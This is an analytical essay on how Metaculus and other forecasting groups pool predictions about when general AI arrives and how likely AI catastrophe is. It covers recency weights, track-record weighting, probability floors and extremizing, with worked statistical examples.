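The date for weakly general AI moved 15 years later between August 2020 and October 2021, then more than 16 years earlier over about a year in 2022 and 2023. The second shift coincided with large advances in language models, but the first is harder to connect to any event.

The weak question had not resolved by January 2026, the 50% date published in 2023. Missing a 50% date is only weak evidence of an error, but if the date was wrong, it was too early, whereas the expert surveys' dates were mostly too late. The question may still be open only because nobody has run the right demonstration.

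The smaller movements in 2026 are also odd, because some came without a visible rise in participation. Between 26 February and 15 March the date for general AI moved seven months earlier, while the number of comments under the question stayed at 650. By June five months of that shift had reversed. Then, in about a month, the date moved 27 months earlier, although the number of forecasters, rounded to the nearest hundred, did not change. Metaculus's method of weighting forecasts can easily produce such jumps.

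### How the Community Prediction is calculated

Metaculus's *FAQ* describes the procedure. The site keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these from oldest to newest. Each then gets a weight that rises with its number. Metaculus has long set the weight of the *n*th forecast in proportion to

$$w_n=e^{\sqrt n}.$$

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus publishes the weighted median of the forecasters' probabilities. For a date question, each forecaster enters a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus averages the cumulative probabilities at each date, as the AI Impacts survey did but with these unequal weights, and publishes the date on which the average reaches 50%. The Community Prediction for a date question is therefore the median of an averaged distribution, though people often describe it as a median of forecasts.

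Replacing the sum of the weights with an integral gives a good approximation to the share held by the newest *m* of *N* forecasts:

$$1-\frac{\sqrt{N-m}-1}{\sqrt N-1}\,e^{\sqrt{N-m}-\sqrt N}.$$

For 1,800 forecasts, about the number on the weak question, this comes to:

| Forecasts | Share of the weight | Share if all counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| The newest one | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| The newest 85 | 65% | 4.7% |
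| The newest 200 | 92% | 11% |
| The newest 400 | 99.4% | 22% |
| The oldest 900 | 0.0003% | 50% |

When a newspaper reports that 1,800 forecasters expect weakly general AI in 2027, nearly all the weight in that forecast comes from about 200 of them. The weight was more concentrated in 2020. When about 20 people had answered, the most recent forecaster had 13% of the weight, which may explain some of the early swings.

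### People who return after news

The weights depend only on the order of the forecasts. The 85 most recent forecasts have 65% of the weight whether people made them in a single day, such as the day after a major model release, or over three years. Readers cannot tell which from the headline number.

The jump in the summer of 2026 shows how few people such a change requires. In June, according to Metaculus's listing of its AI questions, the pooled curve for general AI reached 25% in March 2029 and 50% in February 2033. A straight line between those points gives about 36% by 8 November 2030, the date that Metaculus published in July. About 90 returning forecasters could have raised that 36% to 50% by giving an average probability of 58%. If all 1,900 forecasts had counted equally, the same 90 people could have moved the date by less than five months, even if they had all been certain that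 general AI would arrive immediately. The public record does not show who updated, so the published date could reflect either a small group's forecasts or a real change of mind among most forecasters.

The forecasters who return to update are probably not a random sample. Someone who reads about a breakthrough and thinks it is very important has a reason to log in, while someone who thinks it matters little does not, and their older forecast loses weight as others update. The combined forecast therefore moves too far in whichever direction the news points.

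The site lets people who have not changed their minds be counted by "reaffirming" a forecast, which means entering the same value again. This should move them back to the top of the order, but only if they remember to do it.

The returning forecasters also see the current Community Prediction, unless they choose to hide it. Metaculus hides it when a question first opens, to stop early answers from anchoring later ones, but these two questions have been open for years. The forecaster who moved to 2026 after Gato added that he tends to defer somewhat to the community. Such deference makes the published date change more slowly, because new forecasts partly reflect the old date. It also makes the newest 85 forecasts less independent than they look.

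### Probability on dates that have passed

Unlike a yes-or-no forecast, a date forecast can leave probability on dates that have already passed. If someone gave a 30% chance to the years before 2026 and never updated, that 30% is now assigned to dates when nothing happened. On a busy question the recency weights nearly eliminate very old forecasts, but new ones can also put probability on past dates. Forecasters build their curves from up to five bell-shaped logistic distributions. Suppose somebody uses a single symmetrical one centred two years from now, with a 25% chance that the event comes more than a year before that centre and a 25% chance that it comes more than a year after. On an evenly spaced axis, that curve puts exactly 10% of its probability before today.

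In July 2026, Metaculus gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 23 September 2026 and a 50% chance by 3 September 2027, an increase of about 2.2 percentage points a month. At that pace, only about five points would fall between mid-July and 23 September, which suggests that about 20 points were on dates that had already passed. Removing those points and rescaling the rest would move the median to the date when the original curve reaches 60%, around July 2028, ten months later than the published median.

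Some of this probability may be deliberate. If the weak question shares the rule that the official date is when the system was first publicly described, a forecaster might think that a model released in 2025 already qualifies and that Metaculus will eventually agree. That forecaster would be right to put probability on past dates, but the pooled forecast does not distinguish them from people who did so by accident.

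By default, Metaculus now withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it, and a withdrawn forecast no longer counts in the Community Prediction. Forecasters can change the percentage in their settings. This rule should help in general. On a question open for 100 days, for example, a forecast expires after ten days. However, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020 and is due to close on 1 January 2200, so a forecast entered in 2020 would expire after 18 years, in 2038, a decade after the community expects the event.

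### Limits on what forecasters can enter

The range of dates a question allows also affects the result, mainly at the far end. Some questions have closed bounds, so forecasters cannot put any probability outside the range. Others have open bounds, and all probability beyond the last date is recorded as a single total. The question on weakly general AI runs from 2020 to 2200 with open bounds. In a 2025 reading, 1.5% of the pooled probability lay beyond 2200, which covers both people who expect the technology in 2210 and people who think it will never come. The same reading put 0.1% before March 2020, a date that had passed more than five years earlier. Nobody can have believed this, so it is probably a minimum that the site builds into every curve.

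None of this affects the median date much, but it would make an average date meaningless, as the answers of "never" did in the AI Impacts survey. *Metaculus and medians*, an essay about the site's forecasts for the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, reasonably criticizes publishing only the median. The pooled median was about 248,000 infections, which hid a small chance of many millions that matters a great deal to epidemic planners. Publishing the mean as well would be useful there, but for general AI the mean would mostly reflect where the axis ends. Publishing the chance of arrival by several fixed dates would be more informative.

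For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus limits the probability itself. For years it accepted nothing below 1%, and the minimum is now 0.1%. A minimum matters most for questions about catastrophes. "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?" stood at 1% in July 2026, with 168 forecasters. The current limit alone cannot explain that figure, since another question on the same page, about whether mind uploading will come before AGI, stood at 0.5%. But Metaculus still counts the 1% forecasts of people who chose that number because the site allowed nothing lower and who have not returned since.

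The harm a floor does depends on the aggregation rule. The five forecasters in the opening example gave 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. A floor of 1% would raise the first two to 1%. The median would stay at 1% and the linear pool would rise only from 7.2% to 7.6%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise from 0.74% to 2.9%. A floor doesn't change the median unless the median forecaster is below it. If three of the five believed 0.01%, the true median would be 0.01% but the published median would be 1%, a hundred times too high. Under the present floor it would be ten times too high.

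Even without a floor, a median of 1% doesn't show how high the forecasts above it are. The same weighting formula gives the newest 24 of the 168 forecasts about 65% of the weight, and a median of 1% only requires half the total weight to be at or below 1%. The other half could be at 2% or at 40%, a difference that matters to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

### The case for the design

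Metaculus says it aims for a forecast that responds to big changes in opinion but is fairly insensitive to outliers. Weighting everyone equally seems to work badly on these questions. By 2023, 747 people had answered the weak question. If none of them had updated their forecasts since, equal weighting would still give them 41% of the weight among today's 1,800 forecasters, and the date would partly reflect what people thought before or just after GPT-4.

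Recency weighting also loses little precision by concentrating on so few people. Its weights make 1,800 forecasts statistically equivalent to about 164 equally weighted ones, which would be a serious loss if forecasters' errors were independent. But forecasters share errors, and at a correlation of 0.3, going from 164 people to 1,800 adds almost no precision. The danger lies in which people get the most weight, and a bigger sample of the same kind of people would not reduce it.

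A single outlier also has fairly little effect on the published date. On the July 2026 curve for general AI, one new forecaster who is certain that it will arrive before 2030 would bring the date forward by about three weeks, compared with one day under equal weights. Three weeks is small next to the more than eight years between the 25% and 75% dates, but a coordinated group of fifty or a hundred accounts could move the date a lot.

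Some evidence also suggests that the full crowd forecasts better than a smaller, more select one. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions with versions restricted to the 5 to 30 people with the best past performance, and the restricted versions almost always did worse. However, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that forecasts were less accurate on questions where the prediction had moved more, with a correlation of 0.26 between movement and the Brier score. Hard questions probably cause both the movement and the errors, so this does not show that the weighting is at fault, but it is still a reason for caution about a date that has moved by decades.

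*Kairosis* (2024) uses another way to track news, which is to estimate when opinion shifted. Its method, Bayesian change-point detection, calculates the probability, for each moment in a question's life, that the forecasts before and after it come from different distributions. It adds up these probabilities over time, so that a forecast's weight is the probability that the shift had already happened by the time of the forecast. If there is an 80% chance that opinion changed on 1 March and a 20% chance that it changed on 1 January, a February forecast gets a weight of 0.2 and an April forecast a weight of 1. The published number is the weighted median. Hassoun (2025) reports that this method outperformed the standard ones in tests on questions with known outcomes.

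With such a rule, hundreds of forecasts would keep nearly full weight in a quiet year, whereas Metaculus's formula always concentrates weight on the latest few dozen. The seven-month fluctuation in the date during February and March 2026 might then have been smaller. The jump that summer would probably have remained, because the method is designed to respond to real clusters of new opinions and can't detect whether the people who stayed away disagreed. The method also works on single probabilities, so someone would have to adapt it to whole distributions over dates before Metaculus could use it here.

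## The Metaculus Prediction and weighting by track record

The Community Prediction gives the newest forecast the most weight, whoever made it. For years Metaculus also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, by giving more weight to people who had done well on earlier questions and then extremizing the result. Metaculus hoped this would beat the best individual forecasters on the site. It retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and past values now appear only in its Aggregation Explorer tool. The site normally hid the figure until a question closed, so people who quoted Metaculus on AI timelines were mostly quoting the Community Prediction.

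### How Metaculus measured reputation

Metaculus gave every user a reputation score. Each time a question resolved, it compared each participant's points with everyone else's and put the result on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A user's reputation was the average of these results over time. Newcomers started at −0.5, only slightly below the average participant.

The score depended on timing as well as accuracy. Points built up over a question's lifetime, so someone who forecast early earned more than someone who gave the same number a week before the end. If participants gained points on average, an accurate late forecast that earned almost no points lowered the forecaster's reputation. The score thus favoured people with the time to answer many questions early, which is different from knowing a lot about a subject.

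### What the weighting gained

The table compares the two forecasts on four sets of questions. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Questions | Score | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes-or-no questions resolved in 2021 | Brier | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| All yes-or-no questions to 2023, averaged over their lifetimes | Brier | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| 64 yes-or-no questions about AI | Brier | 0.207 | 0.182 |
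| 88 AI questions about dates and quantities | CRPS | 0.096 | 0.103 |

The first two gains are tiny. Being off by $d$ adds $d^2$ to a forecaster's expected Brier score, so being about 3 percentage points off on every question adds 0.001, and being 7 points off adds 0.005.

On yes-or-no questions about AI, the gain was 0.025, equivalent to an error of 16 points. This is the best evidence that weighting by track record helps with AI, but it rests on only 64 questions, so luck affects the scores a lot. Metaculus simulated the outcomes and found that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. On a smaller subset of AI questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.237, about the same as giving every question a 36.5% chance, which was roughly the share that resolved yes.

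For questions about dates and quantities, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier scores for "will the answer fall below this threshold?" over every possible threshold. Spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172 on these questions, and both forecasts did far better. But the Metaculus Prediction did 7% worse than the simpler forecast. The crowd was already too confident on the AI questions where it did worst, and extremizing made it more so. When general AI will arrive is a question about a date, so the method did worse on the type of question that readers care about most.

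None of these comparisons separates reputation weighting from extremizing. The gain on yes-or-no questions may owe a lot to either one.

### The best few against everyone

The finding that a few proven forecasters almost always do worse than the whole crowd comes from a Metaculus employee's test on 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For every question, he ranked the participants by these reputation scores, as they stood before the question opened, and picked the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. He then calculated a recency-weighted median for this group, using the same method as the Community Prediction, and another for everyone else.

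The five forecasters with the highest reputations did worse than the remaining forecasters. Groups of the top 20 or more reliably beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no group did on questions with more. Reputation was still somewhat informative, since randomly chosen groups of the same size did much worse than the selected ones. Yet removing the 5 to 30 people with the lowest reputations also made the crowd slightly worse. This may have mostly removed newcomers, whose reputation score of −0.5 was not evidence of their skill.

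The formula for correlated errors partly explains why group size mattered so much. If any two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.3, the average of five people has 44% of one person's error variance, the average of thirty has 32%, and the average of two hundred has 30%. To match a crowd of two hundred, each member of a group of five would need an error variance 31% lower than a crowd member's, while each member of a group of thirty would need one only 6% lower.

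The test also scored forecasts over a question's whole lifetime, which gave the crowd another advantage. If ten excellent forecasters answer in the same week and never return, their forecasts are stale a year later, while a crowd of two hundred usually includes someone who has just read the news. A select group that met every month might do better, but this test could not show that. In 2014, however, Mannes and colleagues compared select crowds with whole crowds across 90 data sets and found the select crowds slightly better.

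Metaculus's professionals also do considerably better than the crowd. On the skill scale in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the site's Pro Forecasters score 36 and the Community Prediction about 22. The scale uses logarithmic scores, so a gap of 14 points means that the Pros gave roughly 15% more probability to what happened, such as 57% where the crowd gave 50%. Metaculus chooses Pros for their records and for a history of explaining their forecasts clearly. In its 2026 tournament, ten of them had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The employee's test had no such arrangements and used forecasts from people with good records who had happened to answer. The benefit of selecting forecasters may therefore come largely from the paid work they do afterwards.

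### Why good weights are hard to find

Researchers call the surprising success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle. Simple averages do well largely because even ideal weights would improve accuracy only slightly, and errors in estimating the weights can easily cancel that improvement.

Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with variance 1 for the better one and 1.5 for the other. The ideal weights are 60% and 40%, and the combined error then has a variance of

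$$0.6^2\times 1+0.4^2\times 1.5=0.6.$$

Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% worse than the best weights, and so do weights of 70% and 30%. Giving the better forecaster ten percentage points too much weight therefore removes the whole benefit of unequal weights. If the errors follow a normal distribution, weights estimated from past results need about 23 resolved questions to do as well on average as equal ones. Weighting a real pool also requires estimating the correlation between each pair of forecasters' errors, which means 435 correlations for thirty forecasters.

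Track records also contain less information when their questions are related. Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a new strain of mpox. Anyone who correctly predicted whether the disease would spread was probably right about most of the countries, and an unweighted record would count that one prediction up to 15 times. In a 2024 tournament for AI forecasting systems, Metaculus gave related questions less weight, so that a group of three counted as 1.5 questions. One system that had answered more than 100 questions fell from 18th place to 36th. The system then doing best against professional forecasters had a 95% confidence interval of −14 to +28 points, so it could have been clearly worse than them or much better. People's records have the same problem, and few people on Metaculus have answered a hundred questions about AI.

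### A record earned where little changes

Weighting by reputation could also bias AI forecasts towards the status quo. About 70% of questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve No, and No often means that nothing unusual happened. A forecaster who said 30% every time would get a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. In its standard instructions for forecasting bots, Metaculus advises that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for questions that close within a few months, and following it helps forecasters build a reputation. But a person who expects AI to transform the economy is forecasting a large departure from the status quo.

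Short track records are a poor way to distinguish a cautious forecaster from one who takes sudden change seriously. Suppose one person says 2% and another says 10% on each of twenty questions about abrupt breaks. If one of the breaks happens, the cautious person has the better Brier score, 0.048 against 0.050, although breaks happened two and a half times as often as they predicted. Even if 10% is the right probability for every question, the cautious person has a 39% chance of finishing with the better score.

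For example, in early 2025 Metaculus's Pros gave a 0.7% chance that one of its bots would finish in the top 100 of a quarterly tournament. The bots then ranked 277th and 299th, and one Pro expected them to stay there, but a bot reached the top 100. The bots' own forecast was 81%, but they were partly lucky, because they had failed to find their current rank and were simply optimistic about AI. Metaculus chose this question as one of the Pros' worst defeats, so it shows how the habit can fail but not how often.

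The 2022 tournament on long-term threats included both superforecasters and specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four questions about AI progress, while specialists gave 24.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices, so a general track record would have hidden the difference on AI.

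An equal linear pool of the two groups assigns a 17% probability to the actual AI outcomes. Doubling the superforecasters' weight, as their earlier records might have suggested, lowers that to 15%, while doubling the specialists' weight raises it to 20%. Weighting by track record would have made the error somewhat worse, but no weighting of these two groups could have assigned more than 24.6% to the actual outcomes.

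### Track records on AI questions

In the 2022 tournament, proven forecasters looked too conservative about AI, but the Metaculus Prediction's own record is more mixed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, with cash prizes and horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. The foundation scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed.

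The forecasts were unbiased on average only because errors in opposite directions cancelled. The Metaculus Prediction underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. It overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market values. A crowd that always expected continuity would not have made these overestimates.

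Those overestimates are weak evidence about AI capability, though. One computing question tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations instead of training AI, and the number of papers published in six months depends on conference dates. The weighted crowd was too cautious on the benchmark questions, which were the closest to what people mean by AI progress.

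The tournament's average score was also modest, at 0.70 on a logarithmic scale where spreading probability evenly earns zero, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's questions about dates and quantities. Adding forecasters did not improve accuracy, at least between 25 and 100 people. An earlier, smaller tournament, which mixed top Metaculus forecasters with AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on its 11 date and quantity questions and showed no bias. The difference could come from the mix of people or from easier questions, but 11 questions are too few to tell.

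Most of the questions in both tournaments resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so they reflect an earlier period. A more recent test is a survey by the website AI Digest about AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, analysed the results with the organisers. The 421 participants came mainly through social media and a newsletter and were not selected for accuracy. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, much earlier than most expert surveys suggest.

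| Question for the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
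| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

An unweighted median was close on three of the five benchmarks and too low on the other two. Although the crowd was unusually optimistic about AI, its revenue forecast was off by almost half. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a current figure, forecasters who assumed revenue would triple would have predicted only about $19 billion.

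Some of the accuracy came from luck. OpenAI announced a much better FrontierMath score while the survey was open. The median answer was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and the median of all the answers was almost exactly right. Participants could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges did so on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue.

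The most awkward finding for reputation weighting is that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate on the benchmarks. The second group did slightly better, but the gap could easily be chance. Their forecasts for a single year hardly distinguish the two views, so even a track record built entirely on AI questions would give no good reason to favour one group's date for general AI. The groups disagree partly about whether rising benchmark scores lead to human-level machines at all, and one year's scores cannot test that.

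Even a strong forecaster has since underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published new predictions in January 2026. By early March, according to her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time was clearly too conservative. Later that year, amid news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she concluded that she had also been wrong to predict that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though on review this was less clear.

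Superforecasters have also changed their minds more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On the ten-level scale, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 and experts by 0.20, although the superforecasters' average was still lower. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the median expert. In 2022, giving proven forecasters more weight would have lowered estimates of AI progress, but now it would make the predicted date for eight-hour tasks earlier.

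### Samotsvety's 25%

Samotsvety, a group that selects its members for accuracy, has given a much higher estimate of AI risk than Metaculus. It began as a team in a forecasting competition and later invited people with very strong records, mostly from the website Good Judgment Open. Others joined through social connections. In September, Samotsvety (2022) estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, would take over by 2100, barring some other catastrophe first. Metaculus's estimate of catastrophe from AI was 2% to 2.5% at the time.

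Eleven members gave forecasts, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The member who ran the survey dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine. Dropping those two forecasts had little effect. In log-odds, 3% is −3.48, 91.5% is +2.38, and the published 25% is −1.10. Putting the two extremes back gives

$$\frac{9\times(-1.10)-3.48+2.38}{11}=-1.00,$$

or about 27%.

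The choice of pooling rule cannot explain the gap with Metaculus either. The lowest of the eleven forecasts was above Metaculus's figure, and no average or median can fall below its lowest input. The difference therefore came from the people, the work they put in and the question. The questions differed slightly because Metaculus's number came from a series on catastrophes that kill a large share of humanity, and an AI takeover need not do that. Most of the Samotsvety members had also read a long report on the subject and discussed it over several weekly meetings, while the survey's organiser guessed that fewer than 20% of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done as much.

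But some members had also been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as one of the world's main problems, before they joined the group. The five who had not been heavily involved gave a pooled forecast of 14%. The overall pool was about 27%, so the other six must have averaged roughly 40%, if dropping the extremes made little difference in the smaller group too. Both subgroups contained proven forecasters, so their records cannot show which forecast was closer to the truth. The six may have given a higher number because they had studied the arguments longer, or because they shared the views of their social circle.

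Samotsvety is skilled at forecasting ordinary questions, though exactly how skilled is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* (2026) places crowds at 25 on a rough scale, professional forecasters at 35 and Samotsvety at 40 to 50. The higher figure comes from the group's own track-record page, which the essay describes as something of an advertisement.

Samotsvety's record justifies trusting the group over an anonymous crowd on elections or wars in the coming year, and taking its members' arguments about AI seriously. It does not justify treating a 25% estimate as ten times better informed than a 2% estimate. No Samotsvety member has a record on events eighty years away, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk.

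A small expert group also gives each member a lot of influence. Samotsvety (2024) published forecasts of possible precursors to existential catastrophe. For accidents involving biology or chemistry, three people gave 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and the pooled figure was 2.6%. Without the 10% forecast, it would have been 1.3%.

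## The Good Judgment Project's extremizing rule applied to AI risk

The Metaculus Prediction extremized its weighted pool, a practice that owes much of its reputation to the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament with 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April 2013. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) report in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that the project recruited thousands of forecasters, paid each of them $150 regardless of accuracy, and clearly won the tournament.

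The project's final step was to extremize the pooled forecast, which means moving it further from 50%. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote Tetlock's rule of thumb, which turns a pooled 70% into perhaps 85% and a pooled 30% into 15%. This roughly doubles the forecast's distance from 50% in log-odds. The same doubling turns a 3% risk of extinction from AI into about 0.1%. Whether this improves the forecast depends on why the rule worked for the project.

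### What extremizing gained

*Probability aggregation in time-series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) tested several pooling methods on forecasts from 2,365 of the project's forecasters on 166 questions. It calculated a pooled forecast for each day a question was open, and tuned each method only on questions other than those used to score it. A moving average of the probabilities had a Brier score of 0.111, and extremizing that average lowered it to 0.104, an improvement equivalent to removing an error of about 8 percentage points from every forecast. Averaging log-odds and then extremizing gave 0.102, and the best model, which also estimated how underconfident different groups of forecasters were, reached 0.096.

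These data provide little evidence about very small probabilities. The researchers reversed the wording of some questions so that exactly half of the 166 resolved yes, which set the base rate at 50%. They also changed forecasts of 0% to 1%, so the lowest individual forecast in the data was 1%. The Brier score barely penalizes mistakes about such small probabilities.

The tournament's scoring may also have exaggerated the benefit. It averaged each forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question was open, so a question that closed after two weeks counted as much as one that lasted a year. Sempere and Lawsen describe an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise cannot happen that year. If it happens, the question closes and those two weeks determine the whole score, but otherwise they count for only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected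 score by starting at 74%, even though the true probability is 10%.

In another of their examples, this score rewards someone who believes 60% for reporting 75%, so a team that tuned its method to the score could have extremized too much. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small, and results on the 166 questions support this. Averaging log-odds and extremizing beats the moving average by 12% when every question counts equally, which has the flaw, and by 8% when every day counts equally, which largely avoids it.

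### Adding evidence instead of blending it

The theoretical case for extremizing starts from the fact that independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds. Let $\ell_0$ be the log-odds that all forecasters start from, and let forecaster *i* hold evidence that shifts them by $e_i$, to $\ell_i=\ell_0+e_i$. If the *k* pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, somebody who had seen all of them would reach

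$$\ell_0+\sum_i e_i=\ell_0+k\,(\bar\ell-\ell_0),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the mean of the forecasters' log-odds. The geometric mean of odds stops at $\bar\ell$, which contains only the average piece of evidence. To recover the total, one has to multiply the distance from $\ell_0$ by *k*, which is extremizing with the shared starting point as the reference.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. If a coin drawn at random is tossed and lands heads, the probability that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. Two forecasters who each see one toss land heads will therefore both say 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the right combined answer is 2/3, but if they saw separate tosses of the same coin, it is 4/5, which is 2/3 with its log-odds doubled. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so nobody can work out the right extremizing factor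 from them alone.

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove more generally that any weighted average of differing, calibrated forecasts is underconfident. A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing gives the base rate every time, while one who knows everything gives 0% or 100%, so better information makes forecasts vary more from question to question. An average never varies more than its most variable member, so it cannot reflect more information than one forecaster has. They point out that the median has the same weakness.

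The partial information model of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar covers the cases between the same toss and separate tosses. It treats all the relevant information as a large pool of particles, some positive and some negative, and the event happens if their sum is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of a share $\delta$ of the pool, and any two forecasters have a proportion $\lambda$ of their particles in common. The right factor is then

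$$d=\gamma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-\gamma\delta}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\lambda}.$$

The model applies this factor on the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution and is close to log-odds for moderate probabilities. When each person sees only a small part of the pool, *d* is almost equal to $\gamma$, the formula for the number of independent forecasters that a correlated crowd is worth. For a hundred forecasters who share 30% of their information with one another, the factor is about 3.3. It falls to about 2 if they share half and about 1.1 if they share 90%.

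The researchers tested the model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events, estimating $\delta$ and $\lambda$ for each event from the forecasts alone. It scored 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.132 for the mean. The estimation works by treating similar forecasts as a sign of shared information, and forecasts far from 50% as a sign of well-informed people. That second inference would be badly wrong for extinction, because somebody who dismissed the question by answering 0.01% would look extremely well informed.

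Teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing, and the project's forecasters generally needed less the more expert they rated themselves. Satopää and his co-authors explain that these people know a lot and have most of that knowledge in common. The overlap must be the main reason, because in the formula more knowledge per forecaster (a larger $\delta$) on its own raises the extremizing factor. A panel of AI specialists who discuss the subject with one another resembles such a team more than it resembles the project's scattered volunteers.

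### The choice of reference point

The derivation pushes the pool away from the forecasters' shared starting point, while the project's rule pushes it away from 50%. The two rules agree only if the shared starting point is 50%. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence of rain, so the pool should rise above 30%. Pushing it away from 20% by a factor of 2 raises it to 42%, but pushing it away from 50% by the same factor lowers it to 16%.

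A pooled extinction risk of 3% has odds of 0.03/0.97, or 0.0309. Extremizing by a factor of 2 squares these odds and divides the result by the reference odds. Extremizing away from 50%, where the reference odds are 1, gives new odds of 0.00096, or a risk of about 0.1%. Extremizing away from a shared prior of 0.1%, where the reference odds are 0.001, gives new odds of 0.96, or a risk of about 49%. The table adds other starting points and a factor of 1.1 for forecasters who share 90% of their information.

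| Shared starting point | 3% extremized by a factor of 2 | 3% extremized by a factor of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 4.2% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 5.2% |

With a factor of 2, the result depends mostly on the reference point. For rain, that point comes from weather records, but humanity has never gone extinct, so for extinction it has to come from an argument. Someone who reasons that no technology has yet destroyed humanity will start far lower than someone who reasons from what happened to other species when a more capable one arrived. The forecasters probably did not all use the same starting point, in which case there is no correct reference point to put in the formula.

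The 50% reference also causes trouble when a question has more than two answers. Suppose a panel gives 30%, 30% and 40% to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Doubling the log-odds of each gives 15.5%, 15.5% and 30.8%, which add up to only about 62%. On a timeline, the same rule leaves the 50% date unchanged and moves the dates for all other probabilities closer to it. A factor of 2 would keep the 50% date of 2047 from the 2023 survey of AI researchers but cut the chance by 2027 from 10% to 1.2%, so a reader who looked only at the 50% date would not notice any change.

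### When a pool should become less extreme

When forecasters share evidence, their forecasts can even require the opposite adjustment. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) call this anti-extremizing and derive it by working out what a decision maker should believe after hearing the experts. They distinguish the prior everyone has, the evidence each expert holds privately, and the evidence all the experts have but the decision maker does not.

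In the simplest model, two experts forecast whether a borrower will default, and both start by treating every default rate as equally likely. Each then sees the records of two earlier borrowers. The first sees two defaults and forecasts 75%. The second sees one and forecasts 50%, so the average is 62.5%. If the four records belong to different people, three of the four borrowers defaulted and the correct forecast is 66.7%. If both experts saw the same defaulter, there are only three records, two of them defaults, and the correct forecast is 60%. The average should then move towards the 50% prior, even though the experts' forecasts are the same in both cases.

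Lichtendahl and colleagues find that pooled forecasts usually still need some extremizing. As forecasters have more evidence in common, the pool needs less extremizing and more often needs anti-extremizing. Lichtendahl and colleagues also note that earlier extremizing methods either ignore the prior or set it to one half. In their tests, the forecasters were statistical models predicting loan defaults and defective used cars, which had base rates of 8.5% and 12.3%.

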